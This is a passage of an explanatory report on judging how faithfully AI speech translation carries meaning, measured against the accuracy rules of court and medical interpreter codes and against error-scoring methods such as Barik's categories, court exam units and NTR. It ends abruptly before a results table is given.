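# Evaluating Meaning Fidelity in AI Speech Translation by Human Interpreting Standards

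## How AI speech translation works and how meaning is lost

AI speech translation is software that turns speech in one language into speech or text in another. Its early uses were mostly predictable ones in healthcare, travel and business, and companies now also sell it for meetings, support calls and conferences. Some researchers call it machine interpreting, though Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Interpreting*, accept the argument that this name belongs to future systems that can handle a live situation as a person does. The source is what the speaker said, and the target is what the listener receives in the other language. Professional codes require human interpreters to carry the whole meaning of the source into the target, and evaluators can hold software to the same standard.

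Live translation can be consecutive or simultaneous. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses while the interpreter or AI system translates what was just said. Human interpreters may translate a single sentence or more than fifteen minutes of speech in one turn. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter or system translates while the speaker is still talking, and human interpreters stay two to five seconds behind on average. Dubbing replaces the voice track of a recording with one in the target language, which has to fit the original timing.

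Simultaneous translation lags partly because languages order words differently. Japanese puts the verb last and English needs it near the start, so software translating from Japanese into English must either wait for the verb or guess it. The German translation company DeepL has acknowledged that differences in word order delay its live output, according to The Next Web's *DeepL launches real-time voice-to-voice translation in 40+ languages*. On its research page, DeepL describes translating before the sentence ends and then correcting the subtitles, which viewers see as flicker. Spoken output can't be corrected this way because the listener has already heard the wrong word.

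### One instruction and three faults

Suppose a nurse tells a patient in English, "Take fifteen millilitres at night, and if you get a rash, stop and call us." The patient speaks only Spanish and hears a translation from a phone. The sentence contains a number and a condition, and the translation can fail in three ways.

| Fault | Definition | What the patient hears, in English gloss |
|---|---|---|
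| Omission | Meaning in the source that is absent from the target | "Take fifteen millilitres at night, and if you get a rash, call us." |
| Addition | Meaning in the target that the source did not contain | "Take fifteen millilitres at night for a week, and if you get a rash, stop and call us." |
| Distortion | Meaning that the system rendered but changed | "Take fifty millilitres at night, and if you get a rash, stop and call us." |

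With the omission, the patient may keep taking the medicine until someone at the clinic answers the phone. With the addition, the patient stops after seven days, which nobody advised. The distortion more than triples the dose. Researchers also call an addition a hallucination when a system has invented it, and those in interpreting studies often call a distortion a substitution. The distortion here could also be described as the loss of "fifteen" plus the invention of "fifty", but the usual practice is to count it as one error.

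These definitions concern meaning, not words. A good Spanish translation may be longer or shorter than the English, and it can leave out fillers such as "um". Interpreters also deliberately compress what they hear when time is short. Sperber and colleagues give the example of replacing "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner" with "electrical appliances", and count this among the tactics that save time at some risk to quality. The listener loses very little if this happens in an after-dinner speech, but a patient given the same treatment of a list of three medicines would not know what to take.

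### The instruction in a cascade

In a cascade, one program transcribes the speech, a second translates the text, and a third speaks the translation. Ding (2026) notes in *Machine interpreting competitiveness* that most commercial systems have had this design.

The recogniser converts the nurse's speech into an English sentence. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound similar, and if the recogniser outputs "fifty" by mistake, the translation program receives a well-formed sentence with the wrong dose and translates it correctly. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) states that the translation stage cannot correct transcription errors. This is perhaps a little too strong, because a modern language model given "fifteen millimetres at night" might well use the context to produce millilitres. But nothing in the context shows that "fifty" is wrong, so the errors most likely to go uncorrected are those that produce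 a plausible sentence.

The transcript also leaves out how the nurse spoke. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) lists this loss of prosody (the pitch, stress and timing of speech) among the standing limits of the design. The pauses in the nurse's sentence affect its meaning. A recogniser that puts the full stop in the wrong place may output "Take fifteen millilitres at night and if you get a rash. Stop and call us." Every word is correct, but the patient now hears that a rash is a reason to take another dose.

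Any of the three faults can arise at the translation step, even from a perfect transcript. Hesitant speech is harder to translate because the program must separate false starts ("take fifty, sorry, fifteen") from the intended message. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) examined translations of such speech by several kinds of system and found that missing content, deletion and output in the wrong language were the dominant failures across languages and models. A patient would notice the wrong language at once, but would have no sign that content was missing or deleted.

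Even a correct Spanish translation can lose meaning when it is converted to speech. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, explains that text-to-speech programs usually begin with a front-end that works out how to read the written text aloud, for example by expanding "£1.99" to "one pound ninety nine". An acoustic model then predicts the properties of the sound, and a waveform generator produces the audio. If the translation contains "15 ml", the front-end has to expand it into Spanish words, and a mistake at this step can change the dose the listener hears. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) documents a Vietnamese case in which the speech did not preserve the key numbers in the text. In those tests, numbers, names and foreign words had more effect on the results than sentence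 length. The tests used a speech recogniser to find out what the audio contained, and some apparent errors came from the recogniser, so the evidence needs some care.

There are many ways to speak a sentence, and newer voice models pick one at random from those they have learned. This makes them sound natural but, in King's assessment, less predictable and less stable than older methods. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, measured the effect on text from customer-support calls. They ran each text ten times through Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, a freely available speech model, and compared a transcript of the audio with the original. On texts under 500 words, an average of 2.7% of words came out wrong, and 5.4% in the worst of the ten runs. On texts of 1,500 words or more, the average was 16.6% and the worst run 35.2%. The difference came from skips, in which the voice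 left out ten or more words in a row, and hallucinations, in which at least twenty words in a row were wrong or invented. Their remedy, which detects the failure within seconds and regenerates the passage, brought the worst run on the longest texts down to 3.4%. On another model, VoxCPM2, it only reduced the share of runs on the longest texts that contained a skip or hallucination from 70% to 57%. A single instruction from a nurse is far too short for this kind of collapse, but a system that voices an hour-long lecture as one continuous text is more exposed to it.

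A cascade can therefore show the right dose on screen and speak a wrong one. For this reason, *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) scores the translated text and the spoken output separately.

### The instruction in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model translates the source speech without passing a finished transcript between programs. Papi and colleagues describe the version now popular, which they call a SpeechLLM. An audio encoder turns the sound into numerical representations, an adapter converts these into a form that a large language model can process, and the language model generates the translation. Some of these models also produce speech. Those that produce only text need a separate text-to-speech system, so everything described above about text-to-speech applies to them too.

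This approach is attractive because the model doesn't have to choose between "fifteen" and "fifty" before it starts translating, and the nurse's pauses and stress remain available throughout, though the model may not use them. Some models write a transcript first and then translate from both the transcript and the audio. *Listening or Reading?* tests whether the audio makes any difference by corrupting the transcripts and by using sentences whose meaning depends on prosody. Training data is also limited, because recordings paired with translations are much scarcer than transcribed speech or translated text.

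All three faults can still occur in an end-to-end model. It can output the Spanish for "fifty" or drop the word "stop", and the source of the fault is hard to find. In a cascade, an engineer can read the transcript and the translated text to find the step that failed. An end-to-end model has no such steps, and although many can display a transcript, they may not have used it to produce the translation.

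Studies disagree on which of the two designs is better. Papi and colleagues compared six SpeechLLMs with sixteen other systems, twelve of them cascades, on translating speech into text in thirteen language pairs. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but two recent SpeechLLMs, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat the best of them in some cases. All the models had fewer than 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial ones. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* also found that cascades did better among open models, though commercial systems outperformed open models of both designs. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found the reverse for Nigerian languages, where an end-to-end model with extra training and Google's Gemini 3.1 both beat a cascade. This is probably because recognition errors compound in translation, which would make a cascade a poor choice wherever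 recognition is weak.

Koudounas and colleagues compared complete speech-to-speech systems in ten languages and found that the designs differed by only a few points in translation quality, but by more than 30% in naturalness and in keeping the speaker's voice. On forty short clips of medical dialogue between English and Chinese, however, their raters preferred the older design, the three-program cascade, 70% of the time and the best end-to-end model 17%. The raters were choosing among four systems, not counting errors, but this is the nearest of these results to the nurse's case.

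### Products in use in late 2026

End-to-end models have begun to reach the market. DeepL launched Aure v2 on 26 November (DeepL, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepL Unveils Aure v2, Its Fastest Voice AI Translator Yet* that it replaces the chain of three programs with a single model, works in six languages, and targets support calls and negotiations. In DeepL's own tests, its median delay was half that of the first Aure.

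Google offers live speech-to-speech translation in its Translate app on Android and iOS. According to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, its Gemini 3.5 Live Translate model covers more than 70 languages and speaks continuously, a few seconds behind the speaker. Google has also been testing the model with business customers of its Meet video service, and the ride-hailing company Grab has been trying it on calls between drivers and travellers. In *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android*, Kapur (2026) suggests using live translation for airport announcements and guided tours, and reports that more than a third of live sessions last over five minutes. Cabral (2026) reports in *Zoom launches live voice translation, with Arabic coming in late 2026* that Zoom launched live voice translation for meetings in July, in English, Chinese, French,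 Japanese and Spanish.

Other companies build on rented models. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT-Realtime-Translate, which translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13. Deutsche Telekom has been testing it for customer support, and the video site Vimeo has demonstrated it translating a product education video as it plays. Dubai-based Camb.AI sells speech translation for dubbing. For translation between English and Chinese, Ding tested the translation functions built into Tencent Meeting and Microsoft Teams, along with Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. Ding also notes that interpreting platforms are adding such software for settings ranging from international conferences to community interpreting.

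Google and OpenAI do not include clinics or courts among the suggested uses for their translation models, but a nurse with a phone can still open the Translate app. The limits Google declares for its model mostly concern sound. Google DeepMind warns in *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), a technical summary of the model, that voices may shift, background noise may get through, and language detection can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages or rapid switching. For other limits, it refers readers to the summary of the underlying general model.

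### Why the listener cannot hear the fault

Only someone who can compare the source with the translation can notice that "fifteen" has become "fifty". The nurse knows what was said but cannot follow the Spanish, and the patient understands the Spanish but not the original, so neither can make the comparison.

All three faulty versions of the instruction are also grammatical Spanish and sound like things nurses say. A human interpreter who missed the dose could ask the nurse to repeat it or tell the patient that the number was unclear. Sperber and colleagues say current systems mostly do neither. The software speaks a doubtful number in the same even voice as a certain one. King judges that synthetic voices are now natural enough to pass for human, which can only add to the patient's confidence.

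In conversation, a reply that makes no sense sometimes exposes an error. An instruction to take home gets no reply, or only a "yes, thank you", so an error in it may go unnoticed. An on-screen transcript helps somewhat. All five products in Ding's test displayed one in the source language, so a nurse who glanced at it could catch the "fifty" error if it occurred in speech recognition. But that transcript would not reveal a word lost in translation or in the spoken output.

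Developers and users have three main ways around the problem. They can compare the output with a reference translation, which is a trusted human translation. They can use quality estimation, which *HydraQE* (2026) defines as predicting a translation's quality from the source and the output alone. They can also use back-translation, which turns the Spanish output back into English so that the nurse can check it against what she said.

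## What interpreters' codes of ethics require

Reference translations, quality estimation and back-translation help an evaluator compare a translation with its source, but the evaluator still needs a rule for which differences count as faults. Courts and professional bodies have written such rules for human interpreters. Their codes for both courts and clinics forbid omission, addition and distortion, but the codes differ on tone, on what to do about a mistake, and on how much they leave to the interpreter's judgment.

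### The rule for American courts

US state courts can adopt or adapt the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary*. Its Canon 1 requires a complete and accurate interpretation, "without altering, omitting, or adding anything to what is stated or written". Interpreters may add explanations only with the court's permission.

The commentary to the canon gives two purposes. The English record must reflect precisely what the witness or defendant said, and a person who speaks no English must be on an equal footing with people who do. A footnote defines equal footing as understanding as much as an English speaker of the same education and intelligence would, so the interpreter may not make what is said easier to understand. If a lawyer asks, "Did there come a time when you exited the vehicle?", the Spanish should be just as stiff. A system that delivered the Spanish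 for "Did you get out of the car?" would make the question easier than it was in English. The commentary therefore requires interpreters to preserve register, the level of formality and style. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida includes this requirement in the rule itself, which calls for an interpretation that "preserves the level of language used".

Under the commentary to Canon 1, a word-for-word translation is wrong when it distorts the meaning. For example, when a Spanish-speaking witness says "me tomó el pelo," which literally means that someone took her hair, the interpreter should convey that someone was pulling her leg.

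Interpreters should also render every statement, including obscene, rambling, incoherent and evasive ones, and should leave apparent misstatements alone. If a witness says "Tuesday the fourteenth" and the fourteenth was a Monday, the interpreter has to keep the mistake in English. The commentary doesn't mention false starts, but an interpreter who shortened "I hit, I mean, I pushed him" to "I pushed him" would leave out something a court may want to know, and could hardly claim to have conserved "every element of information". Software that tidies up hesitant speech may therefore be unfit for a hearing, even if it suits a business meeting.

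Interpreters should convey the speaker's emotional emphasis without acting out the emotion. The Supreme Court of Nevada's *Code of Professional Responsibility*, which follows the model code closely, gives the example of a witness who weeps. The interpreter should not weep too, because that might look like mockery, and a sad tone of voice is enough. The judge and jury can see the witness's emotions for themselves. This reasoning would not apply to a system that replaces the speaker's voice on an audio-only call, because the listener may hear nothing of the original.

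### From tone to intent in health care

The National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), a US body, set out its accuracy rules in *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005). Their purpose is to let the parties "know precisely what each speaker has said". Interpreters render everything "without adding, omitting, or substituting", even if it seems redundant, irrelevant or rude, and they replicate the speaker's "register, style, and tone". Before adopting the standards, NCIHC surveyed 632 interpreters and 141 other people, and over 90% of them approved almost every proposed standard.

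NCIHC is revising these standards. It has gathered comments on its *National Code of Ethics for Interpreters in Health Care (Revision Draft)* but has not yet issued the final version. The ban on adding, omitting, distorting or substituting ideas remains, but the wording on tone has changed twice. Under NCIHC's *Accuracy and Completeness*, apparently an earlier version of the draft, interpreters should include the information carried by formality, style, tone of voice and visible expressions. In the current wording, from NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples*, they should "identify and honor the communicative intent of the speaker", which those features may express.

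The difference between replicating a speaker's tone and conveying the speaker's intent affects what a tester would look for. Suppose a doctor fails for the third time to draw blood and says drily, "Well, that's going perfectly." A system could copy the doctor's flat pitch and still leave the patient thinking that all was well, if speakers of the patient's language don't signal irony that way. Software can measure pitch, but only someone who understands the situation can judge whether the irony came across.

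The new wording also makes some cases harder to decide. Under the 2005 standards, an interpreter who hears "myocardial infarction" should not replace it with the Spanish for "heart attack" if Spanish has an equivalent medical term, but may ask the doctor to put it more simply. Under the current draft, interpreters should consider whether their choices promote understanding, and the examples include switching to the patient's preferred term, so a replacement that clearly breaches the 2005 standards is arguably acceptable.

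The rule on correcting mistakes has also changed. The 2005 code required interpreters to correct their errors, and its example was to do so as soon as possible. Under the draft, interpreters assess when and how to correct errors that affect the meaning or the participants' goals. They could therefore leave trivial errors uncorrected, which makes the draft more realistic but also harder to enforce.

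### Australia and the conference booth

The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT) requires its members to follow its *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012), and many Australian agencies and institutions require non-members to follow it too. The code defines accuracy as "optimal and complete message transfer" that preserves "content and intent" without omission or distortion, so it included intent long before the American revision. Interpreters also must not "soften, strengthen or alter" a message. A system that turned "you might need surgery" into "you will need surgery" would break this rule even if it translated every medical term correctly.

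Conference interpreters have a very different code. The 2018 version of the International Association of Conference Interpreters' (AIIC) *Code of professional ethics* (2014) has no article on accuracy, omission or addition. Members agree to keep secrets, to refuse work for which they are not qualified, and to work "with all due professionalism". To secure "the best quality interpretation", the code sets out working conditions. Interpreters should have good sound and a direct view of the speaker, receive in advance any text to be read out, and as a rule not work alone in a booth. They should also avoid the systematic use of relay, in which one interpreter works from another's output.

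This gap is surprising, because conference codes served as models for the others. Petrocheilou's *A code of ethics in public service interpreting* lists accuracy among the principles found in all codes for public service interpreters, and traces those principles to conference codes, especially AIIC's. But the duty of accuracy can't have come from the wording of the 2018 version of AIIC's code. Perhaps conference interpreters thought the duty too obvious to write down, or too hard to define for work in which they constantly choose what to keep.

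### Duties that a transcript cannot test

Someone with a recording and a transcript can check whether the interpreter omitted, added or changed anything. The codes also contain duties of conduct for when interpreters can't interpret accurately or have failed to.

The most basic requirement is to ask about anything unclear. Under the AUSIT code, interpreters ask for repetition or explanation where circumstances permit. NCIHC's draft suggests asking a doctor to spell the name of an unfamiliar drug. Interpreters must also correct their own errors openly. The draft's suggested wording begins, "The interpreter made a mistake." When interpreters speak for themselves, they should make that clear so that nobody mistakes their question for the patient's.

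Interpreters must also report conditions that prevent good work. Canon 8 of the *Model Code of Professional Responsibility for Interpreters in the Judiciary* covers a noisy courtroom, people talking at once, speech that is too fast, unfamiliar terminology and the interpreter's own fatigue. Under NCIHC's 2005 standards, interpreters on a long assignment should say when tiredness might affect their accuracy. An Australian interpreter who finds a job beyond their competence must tell the client immediately, and then either withdraw or find another acceptable solution.

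These duties matter because sometimes no accurate rendering is available. Suppose a passing lorry drowns out the dose in the nurse's instruction. An interpreter can only ask her to repeat it. A system that guessed "fifteen" correctly would pass any comparison of source and target, but it would still have broken the codes. Tests on fixed recordings miss this because the system has no speaker to ask.

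The duties can be turned into questions for a test of an AI system:

| Kind | Duty | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Omit nothing | Does every statement, number and condition in the source reach the listener, including asides and pleasantries? |
| Output | Add nothing | Can a bilingual checker trace every statement in the target back to the source? |
| Output | Change nothing | Do names, doses, negations and degrees of certainty stay the same? |
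| Output | Keep the register | Does slang come out as slang, and legal language as legal language? |
| Output | Convey tone and intent | Do listeners to the target notice doubt, anger or irony where listeners to the source do? |
| Output | Don't clean up | If the source is obscene, rambling or mistaken, is the target equally so? |
| Output | Avoid distorting literalism | Does an idiom come out with its meaning intact? |
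| Conduct | Ask when unsure | If noise covers a dose, does the system ask for it again or supply one? |
| Conduct | Correct errors openly | If later speech shows that an earlier rendering was wrong, does the system tell both parties? |
| Conduct | Report limits | Does the system warn users when people talk over each other or switch to a language that it handles badly? |
| Conduct | Speak for oneself | Can listeners tell the system's own messages from the speaker's words? |

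Live subtitles that update automatically only partly meet the duty of correction. The right words eventually appear, but a viewer who read the wrong ones and looked away isn't told of the correction.

### Leaving things out on purpose

Deliberately condensing a list of appliances to "electrical appliances", as conference interpreters do, would breach Canon 1 in an American court and the 2005 standards in an American clinic, but AIIC's code has no rule against it. The AUSIT code bans omission and covers conference work too (it mentions interpreting booths), so Australian conference interpreters face a restriction that AIIC doesn't impose. The word "optimal" in the Australian definition may leave some room for condensing, though the definition also includes "complete".

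When someone speaks too fast in a clinic, the interpreter can ask them to pause or slow down, as the NCIHC standards suggest. In court, the interpreter can tell the judge that a witness is speaking too quickly. An interpreter in a booth usually can't stop the speaker, so some content will be lost. Choosing what to drop will probably do less damage than missing whatever is said when the interpreter falls behind. This is a reasonable defence of condensing in simultaneous work, but it doesn't apply to a consecutive system, which has all the time it needs.

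Evaluators cannot tell from a transcript whether an omission was deliberate or accidental. Downie and Moorkens (2026) show in *What do the metrics mean?* that researchers often disagree about such cases. One study of 65 final-year interpreting students treated omissions as an almost universal error and attributed them to inexperience, while another found that speakers' non-native accents could cause them. These studies disagree only about the cause. Two studies of church interpreting conflict more directly. Karlik (2010) found that interpreters routinely added linking words to help the congregation follow, whereas Makha and Phafoli (2019) counted similar additions as errors. Downie and Moorkens conclude that counting errors without taking context into account is a weakness of method.

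A researcher can ask a human interpreter why they left out a phrase, but an evaluator of translation software usually has only the output. It is therefore useful to ask what the omission prevents the listener from knowing or doing. The audience of a speech about recycling doesn't need the word "cooker", but the people at a customs hearing about an undeclared cooker do.

### What users mean by fidelity

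Asking the people who use interpreters may not settle such cases, because they can disagree about what fidelity means. Downie and Moorkens describe research from 2004 in which Ebru Diriker asked users of simultaneous interpreting at a philosophy conference what mattered most to them. All of them said "fidelity to the meaning of the original speech", but no two agreed on what this meant. This was one event, and philosophers may be unusually demanding about meaning. Still, a questionnaire that asks users to rate "accuracy" should not assume that they all have the same thing in mind.

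Şeyda Eraslan's 2011 doctoral thesis on consecutive interpreting in Turkey found that users' answers also depend on the question. When asked about interpreting in general, users described the interpreter as an uninvolved conduit for information. But they wanted a much more active interpreter who would explain culture-specific terms and clear up misunderstandings when asked about problems at the event they were attending. Downie and Moorkens call this the Eraslan Effect.

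In a 2009 survey by Lee, 67% of legal professionals viewed interpreters as translation machines and only 6% as cultural experts, yet 47% said that interpreters should convey the meaning of culture-bound expressions. The respondents also expected interpreters to reproduce a speaker's grammatical errors, although almost half admitted that such errors made them doubt the interpreting. Users like these could rate a system lower for faithfully reproducing a witness's broken grammar, even though they had asked for it. Satisfaction ratings are therefore poor evidence of fidelity, especially since users can't hear what is missing.

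### One strict rule or a rule that varies

The argument for a strict rule is that the listener, not the interpreter, should decide what matters. A patient's remark about her grandmother's herbal tea may sound like small talk but explain a drug reaction. If the interpreter drops it, the doctor can't judge whether it matters. A strict rule is also easier to enforce, which is important for software because a vendor could otherwise defend any omission as sensible condensing. The Supreme Court of Nevada allows exceptions when effective communication requires them, but it leaves that decision to the court rather than the interpreter.

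Those who want the rule to vary can reply that even the strict version depends on judgment, because someone has to decide when a literal rendering distorts the meaning. Viezzi's *Rules of Professional Conduct* describes code rules on accuracy as "inherently fuzzy", though they seem sound at first sight. Professional bodies have been moving towards greater reliance on judgment. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* puts decisions that weigh context and outcome ahead of "strict rules". In Britain, the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI) set out to make its code less prescriptive and to put more emphasis on professional judgment, and its members adopted a new *Code of Professional Conduct* in October 2025.

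Downie and Moorkens go further, holding that the most powerful measure of quality is how far the interpreting achieved its purpose in the situation where people used it. Used alone, this measure would not protect the nurse's patient. She and the nurse could both leave satisfied, with every apparent purpose achieved and the patient remembering "fifty". Downie and Moorkens do allow for comparing source and target, as a baseline alongside an assessment of the local context.

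Some of the conflict disappears when interpreters make their additions openly. Eraslan's users wanted explanations of cultural terms, and an unmarked explanation counts as an addition under any of the strict codes. But a health care interpreter may point out a cultural misunderstanding to everyone present, and a court interpreter may ask permission to explain a term that has no equivalent. An AI system could do the same if it labelled the explanation as its own, so that the listener wouldn't mistake it for the speaker's words.

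Condensing is harder to resolve because an interpreter in a booth has no time to announce each cut. But an evaluator can use the same definition of an omission everywhere and weight each one according to the setting. The missing cooker then counts as an omission in both the recycling speech and the customs hearing, but it is serious only at the hearing.

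## Counting errors and weighing them

To turn a rule against omission, addition and distortion into a score, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one error, how much weight to give each error, and what to divide the total by. Interpreting researchers, court examiners and subtitling companies have each made these decisions differently, and the same translated sentence can score anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on their choices.

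### Barik's categories

The usual starting point is Barik's (1971) classification for simultaneous interpreting, set out in *A Description of Various Types of Omissions, Additions and Errors of Translation*. *Strategies and Errors in Simultaneous Interpreting* (Bozok and Kıncal, 2022) defines Barik's subtypes roughly as follows.

| Main type | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Omission | Skipping (a word or short phrase); comprehension (the interpreter lost the meaning); delay (the interpreter was still busy with an earlier passage); compounding (material from a missed sentence turns up in another) |
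| Addition | Qualifier; elaboration (an explanation or detail); relationship (a linking word); closure (words that round off an incomplete sentence) |
| Distortion | Mild or gross semantic error (a mistranslated word or term); mild, substantial or gross phrasing change (a reworded sentence that keeps the gist, keeps some of it, or loses it) |

Not every recorded departure from the original is an error. In *Simultaneous interpretation* (2002), Barik treats a substitution as a possible error only if it differs considerably from the original. Barik was stricter about omissions. According to Korpal (2012), Barik accepted only omissions of connectives, articles, and empty fillers and hedges such as "well" and "you see".

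Bozok and Kıncal used the categories without weights. They had four professionals and ten students interpret adapted talks about Syrian refugee children. Working from Turkish into English, the professionals made 314 omissions and 47 gross phrasing changes. About two-thirds of the omissions were skipped words or short phrases, whereas a gross phrasing change loses the speaker's message, so a plain count can exaggerate how much of the problem is omission.

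The subtypes are also hard to apply. Labeling an omission a "comprehension" omission requires guessing what the interpreter was thinking, and that guess makes even less sense for software. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker (2017), in *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling*, call Barik's subdivision misguided because it sorts errors by size, probable cause and severity at once. They keep the three main types, which are much less disputed.

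### Phrases chosen in advance

Test writers for US court interpreter exams choose particular words and phrases from a text as scoring units before any candidate sits the exam. Raters mark each unit right or wrong and don't have to classify errors. According to New Jersey Courts' *How are the interpreter tests graded?*, they grade only these units, and the score is the share that the candidate got right.

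The federal exam draws on transcripts of real trials. Its writers prepare examples of acceptable and unacceptable renderings, then try the exam out and replace units that don't work, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Examinee Handbook* (2024). Vocabulary, including legal terms, idioms and slang, makes up 45% of the units. Another 27% test grammar and the traps of literal translation. The remaining 28% test what the handbook calls conservation, which covers register, numbers, names, intensifiers, and words that an interpreter might drop because of their position in a sentence.

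State exams follow a similar plan. The National Center for State Courts' *Common Oral Interpreting Exam Performance Deficiencies* lists ten categories and explains what each one tests. Candidates must leave weights and measures unconverted and keep every letter of a spelled name in order. The Oregon Judicial Department's *Oral Exam Overview Summary* (2024) illustrates intensifiers by contrasting "very very angry" with "angry". Its example of a position item is the "you know?" at the end of a witness's sentence, which a candidate may think too trivial to interpret. Candidates can earn the point for slang by conveying its meaning without its low register, although the model code for court interpreters requires them to preserve register at work.

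The simultaneous part of Oregon's exam has 75 units in 800 to 850 words, or about one every eleven words. The consecutive part has 90, and each of the two written documents that candidates translate aloud has 25. The Oregon Judicial Department's *Appropriate Passing Scores for Oregon Interpreter Credentials* sets the pass mark at 70% for certification and 80% for master level, and the federal pass mark is also 80%. A candidate for ordinary certification could therefore get 22 of the 75 simultaneous units wrong and still pass that part. The test writers choose phrases that are hard to interpret well, so a 70% pass mark doesn't mean that certified interpreters lose 30% of what people say.

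The method would suit tests of AI systems in some ways, because every system would be scored on the same units and a longer or shorter translation wouldn't change the number of points available. A clinic could write its own units around doses, negations and conditions. But the method detects almost no additions. A system could render all 75 units correctly, invent a sentence between two of them, and still get full marks. It could also omit anything the writers had not selected without losing points. And since every unit is worth one point, a system would lose as much for omitting "you know" as for getting a dose wrong.

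### Weights for severity

In other schemes, raters mark every error they find and weight it by severity. Translation companies and developers of translation software often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters also record the type of each error. In its most common weighting, a major error counts for five points and a minor error for one. Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, note that MQM was designed for translation and needs adapting for interpreting.

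Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker designed NTR for live subtitles in another language. In the method they had in mind, a person translates aloud while listening, and speech recognition turns the spoken translation into subtitles. The formula is:

accuracy = (N − T − R) ÷ N × 100

N is the number of words, T is the total deduction for translation errors, and R is the total deduction for the software's errors in recognising the translator's speech. Researchers who apply NTR to interpreters usually leave R out. Translation errors are either content errors (omissions, additions and substitutions) or form errors (poor grammar, terminology or style).

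| Severity | Deduction | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | A detail is lost, but the listener can follow | "This morning" disappears from a report of when and where a fire started |
| Major | 0.5 | A whole idea is lost | A complete sentence is missing |
| Critical | 1 | The listener gets a false statement that makes sense in context | A cut in public spending of 15% becomes 50% |

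An omission can also be critical if what remains is misleading. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker cite a speaker who mentions questions in the UK but says that the big one is the US and whether it will slip into recession. The subtitles omit "the US and", so "it" seems to refer to the UK. By the same reasoning, a rater should deduct a full point if the nurse's "stop and call us" reaches the patient as "call us".

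An error can be "critical" in NTR even if it couldn't harm anyone. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker apply the label to a film subtitle in which "the warden deprived us of his company" became "you left". Researchers in medical interpreting have instead weighted errors by clinical consequence, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker define N as the number of words in the subtitles (the target text), as do the later studies that spell out the formula. Alonso-Bacigalupe (2023), in *Joining Forces for Quality Assessment in Simultaneous Interpreting*, describes NTR as sensitive to source length but defines N the same way.

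Because N counts the words in the system's output, the score depends on how much the system says. Suppose a speaker says twenty sentences of fifteen words each, and a system translates ten of them perfectly into 150 words and stays silent for the rest. If raters treat each missing sentence as one major omission, they deduct 5 points, and the accuracy is 145 ÷ 150, or 96.7%, even though half the speech is missing. If N were the 300 source words instead, the score would be even higher, at 98.3%. Padding, unlike silence, raises the score, because extra words that raters don't mark as errors increase N and dilute the deductions.

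Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker discuss a related oddity in which a subtitler who leaves three ingredients out of a recipe loses 0.75, but one who drops the whole sentence loses only 0.5. They defend the smaller penalty on the grounds that viewers who see no recipe can't follow a wrong one. This is reasonable for a cookery programme, where viewers can see that they have missed something, but a defendant who hears nothing of a prosecutor's sentence may not know there was one. As a safeguard, the model also has raters write an overall assessment, which takes precedence over the percentage when the two conflict, but people tend to quote only the percentage.

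The usual pass mark is 98%, which NTR inherited from NER, an earlier model for subtitles in the same language as the speech. Korybski, Davitti and colleagues point out in *A Semi-Automated Live Interlingual Communication Workflow Featuring Intralingual Respeaking* (2022) that nobody has validated a threshold for work between languages.

### A court sentence worked through

Braun and Singureanu, of the University of Surrey, applied NTR to AI speech translation from English into Romanian in a mock trial. In one sentence, the court hears that the defendant "is presumed innocent unless and until the evidence satisfies you" of his guilt. To convict, the court must be sure that he dishonestly appropriated property "belonging to another" and meant to deprive the owner of it permanently. In Braun and Singureanu's English gloss, the Romanian version begins by describing the accused as "not guilty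 than and until the evidence pleases you".

They found seven errors. Their labels "serious" and "standard" come from NER and correspond to "critical" and "major".

| Problem in the Romanian | Type and severity | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| A lay listener can't reliably recover the legal presumption, and may take it that the defendant is in fact innocent | Distortion, serious | 1 |
| The legal test of evidence that "satisfies" becomes one of personal satisfaction | Distortion, serious | 1 |
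| The "you" that addresses the court becomes an informal singular "you" | Distortion, serious | 1 |
| The word for "property" suggests land or title, not movable goods | Distortion, standard | 0.5 |
| The phrase for "unless and until" is ungrammatical | Form, standard | 0.5 |
| The verb for "appropriated" has a form that doesn't exist | Form, minor | 0.25 |
| "Of it" is missing | Omission, minor | 0.25 |
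| Total | | 4.5 |

The Romanian sentence has 31 words, so its accuracy is (31 − 4.5) ÷ 31, or 85.5%. Using the English word count, 33, would give 86.4%, so the choice of N makes little difference here.

Some of the deductions are debatable. The informal "you" could count as a style error. In the original model, errors of form can't be critical, so the deduction would fall to 0.5 at most, raising the accuracy to 87.1%. The garbled "unless and until" also seems to be much of the reason the presumption of innocence is hard to recover, so the raters may have deducted twice for the same error. Removing the second deduction as well would raise the accuracy to 88.7%. Under any of these scorings, a defendant who relied on the Romanian would not learn how the court was supposed to decide the case.

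### The Surrey study as a whole

Law students and native speakers took part in the mock trial, which covered common offences and consisted of opening speeches, examination and cross-examination, and closing speeches. The script ran for about 35 minutes at 128 words per minute and included natural features of speech, and difficult terminology and register. Braun and Singureanu gave the unnamed translation system about 400 general legal terms and the proper names, but did not tune it to the case. They submitted the recordings only just before the test.

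The results appear below as points deducted per 100 words.

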